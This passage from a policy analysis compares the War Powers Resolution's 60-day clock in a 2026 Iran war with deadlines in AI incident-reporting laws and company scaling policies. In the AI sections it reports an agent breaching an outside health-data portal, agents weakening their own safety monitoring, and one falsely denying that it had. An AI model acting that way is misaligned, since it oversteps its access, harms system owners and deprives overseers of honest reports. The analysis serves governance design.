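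Trump made the same argument in his letter of 1 May. He wrote that there had been no exchange of fire with Iran since 7 April and that the hostilities that began on 28 February "have terminated". PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that he also made clear that the war might be far from over. At an event in Florida that day, he said "We're in a war".

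There is a reasonable argument for Trump's position. Congress wanted unauthorised fighting to end within 60 days, and on his account it ended on day 36. It would be strange if a president who made peace early were in breach on day 60. Earlier presidents had also treated a lull as the end of one clock and a new attack as the start of another, and Congress had never amended the Resolution to stop them.

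His critics' simplest answer was that section 5(b) requires the president to "terminate any use" of the forces he reported, so ending the shooting isn't enough if he keeps using those forces in the same confrontation. The forces were now enforcing a blockade, which the Supreme Court treated as an act of war during the Civil War. The Pentagon and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel take the same view.

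The condition also includes imminent hostilities, so Anderson argues that the absence of an exchange of fire doesn't matter. Trump was threatening to resume the bombing at any moment, which put American forces at serious risk even by the executive branch's own definition. Earlier presidents had mostly relied on a break in the fighting only when they could plausibly describe the attacks as unrelated and more were not clearly expected.

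Just Security counts the seizure of 19 April as evidence that Trump's statement about exchanges of fire was false. The statement might still be literally true, because an American ship firing on a vessel that doesn't fire back is not an exchange. But the statement was out of date within three days. On 4 May the United States launched Project Freedom, an operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

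Caine described all this as "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations", which is a much higher threshold than the Resolution's. Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the original campaign, which would have given it its own clock. But presidents who relied on separate clocks had sent a new report for each incident, and Anderson found that the administration had not publicly done so for the blockade, the seizure or Project Freedom. The administration treated these events as separate from the original campaign, so they did not keep the old clock running, but it did not start a new clock for them either.

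Inspectors general counted the days differently. A separate statute requires them to oversee foreign military operations that last more than 60 days. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reported that the inspectors general announced the required review on 3 June, while officials still maintained that hostilities were over. Nobody had to persuade the president that this second 60-day limit had passed, perhaps because the only consequence was a review.

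### The second 60 days

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June to preserve the ceasefire while they negotiated. Less than three weeks later, Iran struck merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and on 7 July American forces began a new wave of strikes.

Trump reported these strikes to Congress in a letter dated 10 July. He called them "defensive" and "limited", but said American forces were ready to act until Iran ceased to be a threat, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). On 13 July he announced that he was reimposing the blockade. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) described the 10 July letter as opening a new 60-day window.

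Rep. John Larson's office (2026) called the restart "legally baseless", and Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) described it as an attempt to get around the statute. At the July hearing, Murkowski objected that a president could use a temporary ceasefire to extinguish the clock just as it became "legally inconvenient". Trump justified the strikes by citing Iran's breach of the June memorandum, which makes it difficult to present them as a new war, because the memorandum was the truce in the previous one.

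The table counts the days in three ways. In the first column of numbers, the clock never stopped, which is the view Bridgeman put forward at the Brookings session. The other two columns are based on Hegseth's phrase "pauses or stops". In the second, the clock stopped at the ceasefire and a new one began with the July letter. In the third, it paused for the ceasefire, from 7 April to 7 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Never stopped | Ended and restarted | Paused |
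|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | First report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 April | Ceasefire | 36 | 36, then ends | 36, then pauses |
| 19 April | American destroyer fires on Iranian ship | 48 | No clock | 36 |
| 1 May | "Terminated" letter | **60** | No clock | 36 |
| 4 May | Fighting in the Strait of Hormuz | 63 | No clock | 36 |
| 7 July | American strikes resume | 127 | No clock until the report | 36, resumes |
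| 10 July | Second report | 130 | 0 | 39 |
| 31 July | | 151 | 21 | **60** |
| 8 September | | 190 | **60** | 99 |
| 24 September | War still going on | 206 | 76 | 115 |

The deadline is 1 May, 31 July or 8 September, depending on a rule that the statute doesn't contain. A pause and a stop sound alike in Hegseth's sentence, but the time they allow for fighting differs by 39 days.

The second report also seems to have been late. If the strikes began on 7 July, the report was due by 9 July. A late report doesn't delay the clock, so the restarted clock would have expired on 7 September, a day before the date in the table.

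A fourth possibility is that the first hostilities did end, but only with the memorandum of 17 June. That would support the administration's case for a new clock for the July strikes. But it would also mean that the first round lasted 47 days past its deadline, so Trump would still have broken the law on 1 May. He complied only if the hostilities were over by that date, while the blockade was in force.

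The war also outlasted the second deadline. ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026) reported that 50,000 American troops were still in the region on 24 September. The restarted clock had expired 16 days earlier.

The administration does not appear to have published a legal argument about the September deadline comparable to the one in its letter of 1 May. It may not have thought it needed one. Hegseth had told the Senate in July that the president had "standalone Article 2 authorities", powers that come directly from the Constitution. That argument doesn't depend on how many days have passed, so if it is right, there was no need to stop the clock in May.

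The second clock did influence one senator. Thom Tillis, a Republican, had given the administration 60 days from 10 July, a date he called arbitrary, to convince him that the war was on track. He voted against the war in September, after hearing from officials only the week before.

### When AI reporting clocks start

The main AI laws with deadlines set them for reporting incidents, not for stopping a deployment. Their drafters could not simply copy the Resolution, whose 48-hour reporting deadline runs from the event, because an AI company may not know for weeks what one of its systems has done.

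| Rule | Event | Deadline | Time runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | The developer's learning of the incident, or determining that one occurred |
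| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | Not stated |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | As above, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the company's model was involved |

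SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one caused by loss of control of a model and the other by tampering with or theft of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

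The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted the 72 hours from when a company learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced that December that she was signing a version of the bill, she described the 72 hours as running from "determining that an incident occurred". That trigger could start the clock much later, because a company can learn the facts long before it determines that they amount to an incident.

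Suppose, in an invented case, that an AI agent breaks into an outside computer system on 10 June. An engineer reads the logs and understands what happened on 3 August. On 7 September a company committee decides that the event meets the legal definition. With a 15-day limit, the report is due on:

- 25 June, if time runs from the event;
- 18 August, if it runs from discovery;
- 22 September, if it runs from the company's classification.

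The first deadline passes before anyone at the company knows there is something to report. The last depends on how quickly the committee meets, and never arrives if the committee decides that the event doesn't qualify. Discovery is the best of the three, but it needs a definition. In California's law it could mean discovering what the model did or discovering that this was a "critical safety incident". If a company chooses the second reading, the clock doesn't start until the company has classified the event.

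The European code comes closest to solving this. Its clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. The code also treats repeated incidents in the opposite way to Reagan. A company may combine similar incidents that occur while a report is pending, but it must meet the deadline for the first.

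### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

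The delay was between 63 days, if the breach was on June 30 and the notice came on September 1, and 121 days, if the breach was on June 1 and the notice came on September 30. Both are far longer than any deadline in the table. But a clock that starts at discovery measures a different period. If OpenAI understood in June what its agent had done, it was silent for at least two months. If it found out only in September, while going through old records, it could have met even New York's 72-hour deadline.

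None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia at all:

- **California.** SB 53 was in force, but a breach with minor effects is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, the report would go to California's Office of Emergency Services.
- **New York.** The duty had not yet taken effect.
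- **The European Union.** This is the most arguable case. OpenAI signed the code of practice, which sets five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and includes cyberattacks among them. The duty would depend on whether this breach was "serious" and whether the agent ran on a model that OpenAI had placed on the European market. The report would go to the EU's AI Office in Brussels.
- **Australia.** The country had no incident-reporting law specifically for AI developers. Its privacy law gives organisations 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, but the duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data. Here that was the government, which didn't know.

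A shorter deadline would not have fixed this, because the event was too small to trigger the laws with short deadlines and no law required notifying the victim. A reporting rule for AI agents should cover any unauthorised access to outside systems, however little damage it does, and require the company to notify both the system's owner and a regulator.

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). If a company applies the Tanker War method to severity instead of time, assessing each case separately, it may find none serious enough to report, even when together they reveal a dangerous pattern.

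Four days later OpenAI described two more cases (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. That denial brings the incident close to California's fourth kind, because it was a false statement to the developer about the developer's own monitoring. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. If it concluded that the cases did not show materially increased catastrophic risk, California's 15 days would never begin, even though OpenAI had described both cases in public.

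### New versions and staged releases

A company can't easily restart an incident clock by releasing a new model, because the incident has already happened. A new release could more easily restart the clock under rules about the models themselves, such as a duty to test each new model or a deadline for fixing one that has crossed a threshold.

Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a testing rule that compares each model only with the one before. California requires a company to publish a safety report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Suppose a company interprets "substantially" as four times as capable on some agreed measure, then releases four updates, each twice as capable as the last. No update is substantial by that standard, but the final model is 16 times as capable as the one the company reported on.

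Measuring from the last model that went through the full process fixes this. The second update would then reach the fourfold threshold and trigger a new report, and so would the fourth. Anthropic's October 2024 policy took this approach, comparing each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The six-month limit was a backstop, since Anthropic had no good way to measure how much those improvements added.

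Deadlines for fixing a model have the same weakness. Suppose a company has 60 days to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but each new version gets its own clock. If the company replaces the model every 50 days, six versions with the dangerous ability could be in use for a total of 300 days without any of them reaching its deadline. This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies often update their models for other reasons.

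A company may use a model internally for months, then offer a preview to selected customers, and only then release it to the public. If the clock starts at "deployment", the company can argue that the early stages don't count, even though a model that can attack computer systems may be just as dangerous inside the company. The clock should therefore start when anyone, including the company's own staff, first uses the model outside testing, and the days already counted should carry over to later stages.

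### Writing a rule for stopping

Adding up the time is an obvious remedy for splitting. It would have helped with Iran, where counting the 36 days before the ceasefire would have moved the second deadline from 8 September to 31 July. It would not have helped with the Tanker War, where the six clashes took up only about six of 295 days, so a rule that adds up active days also needs to cover the gaps between them.

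One option is a minimum quiet period. The clock keeps running through any gap shorter than, say, 90 days, and resets only after a longer one. Applied to the cases above, with the number 90 chosen only for illustration:

| Conflict | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker War, October 1987 to April 1988 | 182 days | The clock resets, but the first deadline has already passed on 22 November |
| Tanker War, April to July 1988 | 76 days | The clock keeps running and expires by 19 June, two weeks before the airliner was shot down |
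| Iran-backed militias, October 2023 to January 2024 | All under 90 days | One clock, which expires in late December |
| Iran 2026, on Trump's account | Exactly 90 quiet days, 8 April to 6 July | The clock resets with nothing to spare |
| Iran 2026, counting the 4 May fighting | At most 63 quiet days | The clock never resets, and expired on 1 May |

An earlier deadline would have forced a decision sooner, but it would not necessarily have ended any of these operations, because Congress might have authorised them. The two Iran rows show that even when a rule sets a precise number, people can still dispute what interrupts the quiet period. A rule for wars should say whether a blockade does, and a rule for AI should say whether continued internal use does.

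If the quiet period is long, a company that withdraws a model, fixes it properly and releases it again three weeks later would still have the old clock running. The company should be able to reset the clock early if an outside evaluator confirms that the dangerous ability is gone or that the safeguards work. The company's own statement that it has solved the problem should not be enough, because accepting it would repeat the flaw in the letter of 1 May.

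Just Security describes two reform bills from the Biden administration that contain a useful idea for such a statement. The Senate version would require the president to follow the 48-hour report with a fuller one within seven days. He could skip the fuller report only by certifying that the forces had withdrawn or the situation had otherwise ended, and that he did not intend to send them back. Trump could not easily have signed that certification on 1 May, with a blockade in force and threats of more bombing.

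An AI tripwire could combine these ideas in a few clauses:

1. The clock starts when anyone at the company has good reason to suspect that the condition is met, whether or not the company has classified the event.
2. It attaches to the dangerous ability, and any later model with the same ability inherits the days already used.
3. Withdrawing the model pauses the clock. It resets only after 90 days without use, or when an outside evaluator confirms the fix.
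4. Related incidents count as one, from the date of the first.
5. To stop the clock, a named executive must certify that the condition has ended and that the company has no plans to release the model again unchanged.

The second clause could still lead to disputes about whether two models have the same ability. Holding the company to what it says elsewhere could settle some of them. If it advertises a new version to customers as an improvement on the old one, it should not be able to tell a regulator that the two are unrelated. The United States did something similar when it described the Tanker War one way to Congress and another way to an international court.

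## Making the deadline binding: Congress and the courts

The 60-day limit on the war with Iran expired on 1 May 2026, but American forces stayed. The deadline could bind President Trump only if someone had the power to reject his argument that the hostilities were over and make him stop, and the War Powers Resolution doesn't give anyone that power.

The courts or Congress might enforce the 60-day deadline. Judges have mostly said that Congress should act first. Since 1983, Congress has probably needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to do so. Enforcing the deadline therefore takes a veto-proof majority in practice, even though the resolution was written so that no vote would be needed.

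### Why judges have stayed out

Two doctrines can keep a judge from considering whether a war is legal. Standing requires plaintiffs to show that the conduct they challenge injures them in particular and that a ruling would help. Under the political question doctrine, judges leave some disputes to the president and Congress because the Constitution assigns the subject to them or because a court has no workable standard to apply.

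Members of Congress brought the best-known cases and lost them, as Ruhl recounts:

- *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982) was the suit over American advisers in El Salvador that Judge Green dismissed, partly because Congress had not acted. She did not accept that hearing it would mean dictating foreign policy, since the plaintiffs only wanted her to enforce an existing law.
- *Lowry v. Reagan* (1987) came out of the Tanker War. More than 100 representatives wanted a declaration that Reagan owed Congress a section 4(a)(1) report. The judge dismissed the suit and treated it as mainly a quarrel between the plaintiffs and their fellow legislators.
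- *Campbell v. Clinton* (1999) concerned the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which lasted 78 days. Twenty-six members sued, and the courts held that they lacked standing. The appeals court pointed out that Congress "could have passed a law forbidding" the campaign. It ruled in 2000, months after the bombing had ended.

Many of these judges left room for courts to enforce the Resolution in a "constitutional impasse", in which the president is clearly defying the will of Congress. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, traces the idea to Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about ending a treaty with Taiwan. Powell thought the dispute was not ready for a court because the Senate had not even passed a resolution objecting to President Carter's action.

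Judge Harold Greene reasoned similarly in 1990, when members of Congress sued to stop the first President Bush from attacking Iraq without authorisation. He found the suit premature, but wrote that a court could issue an injunction against such a war at the request of members of Congress.

The impasse test makes sense when no statute settles the matter, as in the Taiwan case. It suits the 60-day clock badly because Congress already expressed its will in 1973, when it passed the Resolution over a veto. Section 5(b) requires an unauthorised war to end if Congress stays silent, so a judge who treats that silence as a lack of objection reverses the default Congress set.

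A later Supreme Court decision may have weakened this obstacle. *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) was about a statute that let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on their passports. The Court held that judges must decide whether a president has violated a statute, and whether the statute is constitutional, even in foreign affairs. Anderson points out that a suit over the 60-day clock would raise just those two questions.

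However, *Zivotofsky* did not change the standing requirement, and trial judges have continued to dismiss war powers cases since 2012. In 2016 a trial judge dismissed a soldier's challenge to the campaign against Islamic State, although an appeals court later vacated the ruling.

### Who could sue

Individual members of Congress are the people most likely to sue over the deadline, but they are among the least likely to have standing. The Supreme Court generally treats a failure to consult Congress as an injury to the institution rather than to its individual members. In 1997 it held that members who had sued over another law lacked standing, even though that law expressly gave them the right to sue. So a designer can't solve the problem just by writing a right to sue into the rule.

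A majority of the House or Senate might do better. Anderson suggests it could argue that it would have voted against the war if Trump had asked for approval, so he nullified its votes by not asking. Anderson doesn't think this argument is airtight.

Service members have a stronger claim to standing because they could die in the war. Courts regularly allowed soldiers facing deployment to challenge the Vietnam War, and a judge ruled before the Gulf War that a soldier had standing. The soldier in the 2016 case lacked standing only because he declined to rely on the risk of injury or death. But professional soldiers who sue the president may damage their careers, and the military can end the case by reassigning the soldier.

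Anderson also suggests states as plaintiffs. State universities in California and Virginia may have to refund tuition to students called up for military service, which would give those states a financial loss to sue over. The loss is small for a lawsuit challenging a war, but courts have accepted comparable claims in other fields.

In September, NIAC Action, an advocacy group for Iranian Americans, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional, according to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026). The group relies on Congress's constitutional power to declare war. That argument may be harder to win than one based on the statutory 60-day clock, because *Zivotofsky* concerned a conflict with a statute.

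### How Congress lost its simple majority

Congress wrote section 5(c) to let a simple majority of each house end a war without facing a veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in immigration law. The House, acting alone, had used it to overturn the executive branch's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that when Congress changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislative branch, both houses must pass the measure and send it to the president. In his dissent, Justice Byron White listed section 5(c) among the provisions that the ruling would invalidate.

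Most lawyers agree with White about section 5(c), but no court has ruled on it. The advocacy group Demand Progress argues in *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution* that the provision survives *Chadha*. In that case, the group reasons, Congress was trying to take back a power it had delegated. Congress never delegated the power to start a war, so on this view a resolution under section 5(c) only enforces an existing limit.

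Some respected constitutional scholars have held versions of this serious argument, but winning it would gain Congress less than it seems. If the Constitution or section 5(b) already required the president to withdraw, a court could enforce that duty without the resolution. If neither did, the resolution would impose a new duty, and *Chadha* would apply.

If every member votes, 218 representatives or 51 senators can refuse a president who has to ask for permission to fight. If he fights without asking and vetoes a joint resolution to stop him, his opponents need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the veto, so he can continue with the support of only 34 senators.

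### The Iran votes

The two houses voted on different kinds of measure for much of 2026. The House has a fast track only for concurrent resolutions. In the Senate, sponsors usually prefer joint resolutions, which have their own fast track there and would have the force of law if they survived a veto. The table gives the main votes, including three early House votes listed by Legis1, a site that tracks legislation.

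| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | House | Concurrent resolution 38 | 212–219 | Fails |
| 16 April | House | Concurrent resolution 40 | 213–214 | Fails |
| 30 April | Senate | Joint resolution 184 | 47–50 | Fails |
| 14 May | House | Concurrent resolution 75 | 212–212 | Fails on a tie |
| 19 May | Senate | Joint resolution 185 | 50–47 | Leaves committee |
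| 3 June | House | Concurrent resolution 86 | 215–208 | Passes |
| 16 June | Senate | Motion to move another measure out of committee | 47–48 | Fails |
| 23 June | Senate | Concurrent resolution 86 | 50–48 | Passes; both houses have now agreed |
| 24 September | Senate | Concurrent resolution 89, already through the House | 49–50 | Fails |
| 19 November | Senate | Concurrent resolution 93, already through the House | 48–51 | Fails |

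The outcome of the Senate vote on 23 June depended on the absence of two Republicans. Four others supported the measure, while the two absentees, including Mitch McConnell, who had recently been in hospital, had opposed earlier ones (Outside the Beltway's *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War* (2026)). A concurrent resolution needed no preliminary votes, so the Democrats could go straight to final passage while the two were away (Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026)). If both had been present and opposed, the vote would have been 50–50, and Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie against the measure.

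The majority lasted a day. On 24 June Trump and Senator Bill Cassidy, one of the four Republicans, had a shouting match over lunch. Vance and the special envoy Steve Witkoff later briefed Cassidy, and that night he helped block a separate measure on the war (ABC News, *In reversal, Senate votes to block war powers resolution*, 2026).

In September Thom Tillis replaced Cassidy among the four Republicans, but one Democrat was absent and the measure lost by one vote. DeCamp notes in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) that Vance could have broken a tie then too.

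By November the Republican supporters were down to Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul (Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026)). The vote came just over two weeks after midterm elections in which Republicans suffered sweeping defeats, largely tied to frustration with the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. If the absent senators had voted as their parties mostly did, the three measures would have received 50, 50 and 49 votes, each short of a majority of the full Senate.

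### What the June resolution changed

The final text, U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), directs the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran. It exempts forces needed to defend the United States or its allies and partners from imminent attack, provided that he complies with section 5(b). The president already claimed to be complying with section 5(b) and described his later strikes as defensive, so he could have accepted the resolution and still argued that the exemption applied.

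The president did not accept the resolution. The White House held that such measures "lack the force of law" and that courts should treat them as unconstitutional, according to The American Spectator's *Congress’s Iran War Vote Is More Symbol Than Law*. Representative Gregory Meeks, the resolution's sponsor, insisted that it was binding. Two weeks after the Senate vote, American forces resumed their strikes.

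It was still the first time both houses had used section 5(c). Ruhl counts a 1993 resolution on Somalia as an earlier case, but the Congressional Research Service reports that, as of June 2025, the Senate had never passed a section 5(c) resolution.

The resolution may have its main effect in court. Presidents defend their unilateral wars partly by pointing to Congress's long history of allowing them. In his June article, Anderson argues that a formal vote by both houses undermines that defence, even if it lacks the force of law.

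He relies on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In that case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Before June, Trump could argue that Congress had been silent about Iran, although section 5(b) already counted against him. That argument was much harder to make after June.

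The resolution also looks like the impasse that judges have looked for since *Crockett*, but Congress needs a plaintiff to take it to court. Meeks has proposed a measure that would direct the Speaker to sue, which could help with standing because the House itself would be the plaintiff. The House would have to pass that measure under leaders who tried to block the June resolution.

As DeCamp points out, the later defeats did not repeal the June resolution. But a government lawyer could argue that the Senate has since declined twice to repeat its instruction, and that the strikes after 7 July belong to a new conflict that the June text never covered. A judge might well take this argument seriously, because Powell's opinion in the Taiwan case depended on the Senate's failure to pass a resolution.

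### Does a missed deadline still matter?

Anderson's May article makes the best case for the 60-day clock. He thinks its record so far doesn't make it useless. He accepts that it isn't a hard cut-off, but argues that being seen to ignore it still does a president some harm.

One sign is the habit of adjusting operations so that the president can claim to comply, which Anderson calls "conspicuous compliance". Examples include Trump's letter of 1 May and his officials' description of Project Freedom as separate, defensive and temporary. The arguments may be poor, but they commit the president to a version of events. If he says the fighting is over, a return to full-scale bombing makes him look dishonest and helps anyone who wants to sue.

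The other sign is in Congress, where a senator who doesn't want to attack a president of the same party over a war can make the more neutral complaint that he has broken a deadline. Collins did this on 30 April, the day before the deadline, when she became the second Republican to support a Senate measure to end the war and gave the 60-day limit as her reason. Such senators matter more as a war goes on, because the president needs Congress to pay for it.

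Events in May and June fit this account well. Supporters of withdrawal had fallen short in both houses in April, but within five weeks of the deadline they had won a vote in each. The deadline was not the only cause. Anderson's June article also lists the war's growing unpopularity and the success of Trump-backed challengers against sitting Republicans, including Cassidy. A senator who has lost his party's nomination has less reason to fear the president. But Collins gave the deadline as her reason, and Trump seems to have cared about the House vote. He called it unpatriotic and said the Republicans who backed it should be ashamed (Zengerle, 2026, *Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?*).

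Events after June fit less well with the idea that the clock was shaping operations. If it were, the weeks before the restarted clock expired on 8 September should have been quiet. August mostly was, but American strikes on an island in the Strait of Hormuz led to an exchange of fire on 31 August. The administration also seems to have tried much less hard to look compliant in September than in May. In the Senate, support peaked at 50 and then slipped, even though the war had become longer, costlier and more clearly past its limit.

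Anderson wrote in May that nothing would stop Trump from resuming major combat the next day, and that defying the deadline would only raise the risk of serious resistance later. That claim has held up. The missed deadline gave some legislators a reason to change sides, but too few did to override a veto. In the June votes, supporters were 67 votes short of two-thirds of those voting in the House and 16 short in the Senate.

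### Cutting off the money

Congress has one way to impose a restriction that a president can't easily veto, which is to put it in a spending bill that he needs in order to run the government.

In 1973 Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off its funds, after a lawsuit had failed to stop it. President Nixon vetoed a bill containing a cut-off in June, and Congress could not override him. Congress then attached a cut-off to spending bills that the government needed by 1 July, and Nixon signed them after negotiating a delay until 15 August. Meanwhile Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers persuaded a federal judge in New York to order an end to the bombing, but an appeals court reversed him, and the bombing continued until the money ran out on 15 August.

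The cut-off worked because it had two features that the Resolution, passed a few months later, lacked. It took effect on a set calendar date, so nobody had to decide whether "hostilities" existed. Officials also had a personal reason to obey it, since federal law makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided.

Congress had a smaller success during Trump's first term. Both houses passed a joint resolution to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed it. The same coalition later put some limits into annual defence bills, which he accepted because he needed the rest of the legislation.

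One drawback is that members of Congress hate to look as if they are abandoning troops in the field, so they often vote for the money whatever they think of the war. Another is that the executive branch and some judges have then treated the money as approval of the war. Anderson advises Congress to state in every funding bill that the bill does not authorise war.

### Bills to rewrite the clock

In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed the National Security Powers Act, which would have replaced the War Powers Resolution. Representatives Jim McGovern and Peter Meijer introduced a similar bill in the House. Neither bill became law. Three of the Senate bill's changes relate directly to the failures described so far.

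| Change | What it would repair | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of hostilities that covers any lethal force by or against American forces, even if remote or intermittent | The arguments about Libya, the boat strikes and gaps between clashes | Who corrects a president who misapplies the definition |
| A 20-day limit instead of 60 | Time to prepare a way around the deadline | Enforcement: a president can ignore day 20 as easily as day 60 |
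| Automatic loss of funding at the deadline | The veto: the president would need a vote to continue, and Congress would need none to stop him | Who finds that the deadline has passed |

The shorter limit would have mattered in the Iran war. A 20-day limit, counted from Trump's report of 2 March, would have expired on 22 March, 16 days before the ceasefire. He could not have said that hostilities were over while American aircraft were still bombing. He might have used another argument, probably a more radical one, such as that the law is unconstitutional. Courts would find that easier to review than a dispute about whether a ceasefire ends hostilities.

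The funding cut-off is the most important of the three because it restores the default that Congress wanted in 1973. But it depends heavily on how "hostilities" is defined. If funding stops 20 days after hostilities begin, lawyers who work for the president are the first to decide whether it has stopped. If the 2021 bill had left the word undefined, as the 1973 resolution did, the administration could have argued in November 2025 that the boat strikes were not hostilities and that their funding could continue.

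Another easy repair would help: the fast track for authorising a war should stay open to new bills until the forces have left. It currently closes to them 30 days before the deadline. When Murkowski proposed after that cutoff to authorise the Iran war with conditions, such as measures of success and criteria for leaving, Senate leaders refused to fast-track it. Legislators who wanted neither to end the war at once nor to let the president wage it without conditions therefore had no guaranteed vote when the deadline arrived.

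Any of these reforms would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution in 1973, when the Watergate scandal had weakened him. Without those votes, Congress would have to attach the reform to a bill that the president needs.

### Choosing an enforcer

An enforcer needs a legal right to act, a motive to use it, and a remedy that the president can't cancel. In war powers cases, lawyers call this legal right "standing". Congress can withhold money without a court's permission, so it doesn't need standing to do that. The table applies these tests to the enforcers above.

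| Enforcer | Right to act | Motive | Remedy that survives a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual members of Congress, in court | Usually not | Strong | A court order would, but they rarely get that far |
| The House or Senate, in court | Arguable | Only when a majority and its leaders oppose the war | Yes |
| Service members, in court | Probably | Weak, because of their careers | Yes, unless reassignment ends the case |
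| States, in court | Arguable | Strong where the other party governs | Yes |
| Congress, by joint resolution | Yes | Varies with party | No |
| Congress, by refusing money | Yes | Weak while troops are fighting | Yes |

No row is strong in all three columns, which is the best short explanation of why the 60-day deadline has not bound presidents. The people who most want to enforce it can't get a court to hear them, and those with the strongest claim to a hearing have the most to lose.

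Anyone writing a deadline for an AI company should fill in the same table before choosing the number of days. The company's equivalent of a veto is any power to undo the enforcer's decision, such as the power to rewrite its own policy, end an evaluator's contract or dismiss the officer who objects. The rule should name at least one enforcer who has a legal right to act, loses something by staying silent, and can impose a consequence that stays in force while the company appeals.

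## What AI companies and AI laws require once a threshold is reached

An AI company can escape its own deadline by rewriting the rule, without having to argue, as presidents do, about what counts as "hostilities." Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, and withdrew the promise in February 2026. Less than six months later, though, OpenAI slowed work on a model because its own framework required it. Since August 2026, the European Union has had the power to demand that a company take a model off the market.

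### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, assigned a set of safeguards to each level of dangerous ability. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause development and deployment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

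The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how it widened. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

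The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company loosened other parts of the policy too. At first, the policy automatically required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. From October 2024, that ability only led to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that reaching the threshold it had set called for the stricter standard. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

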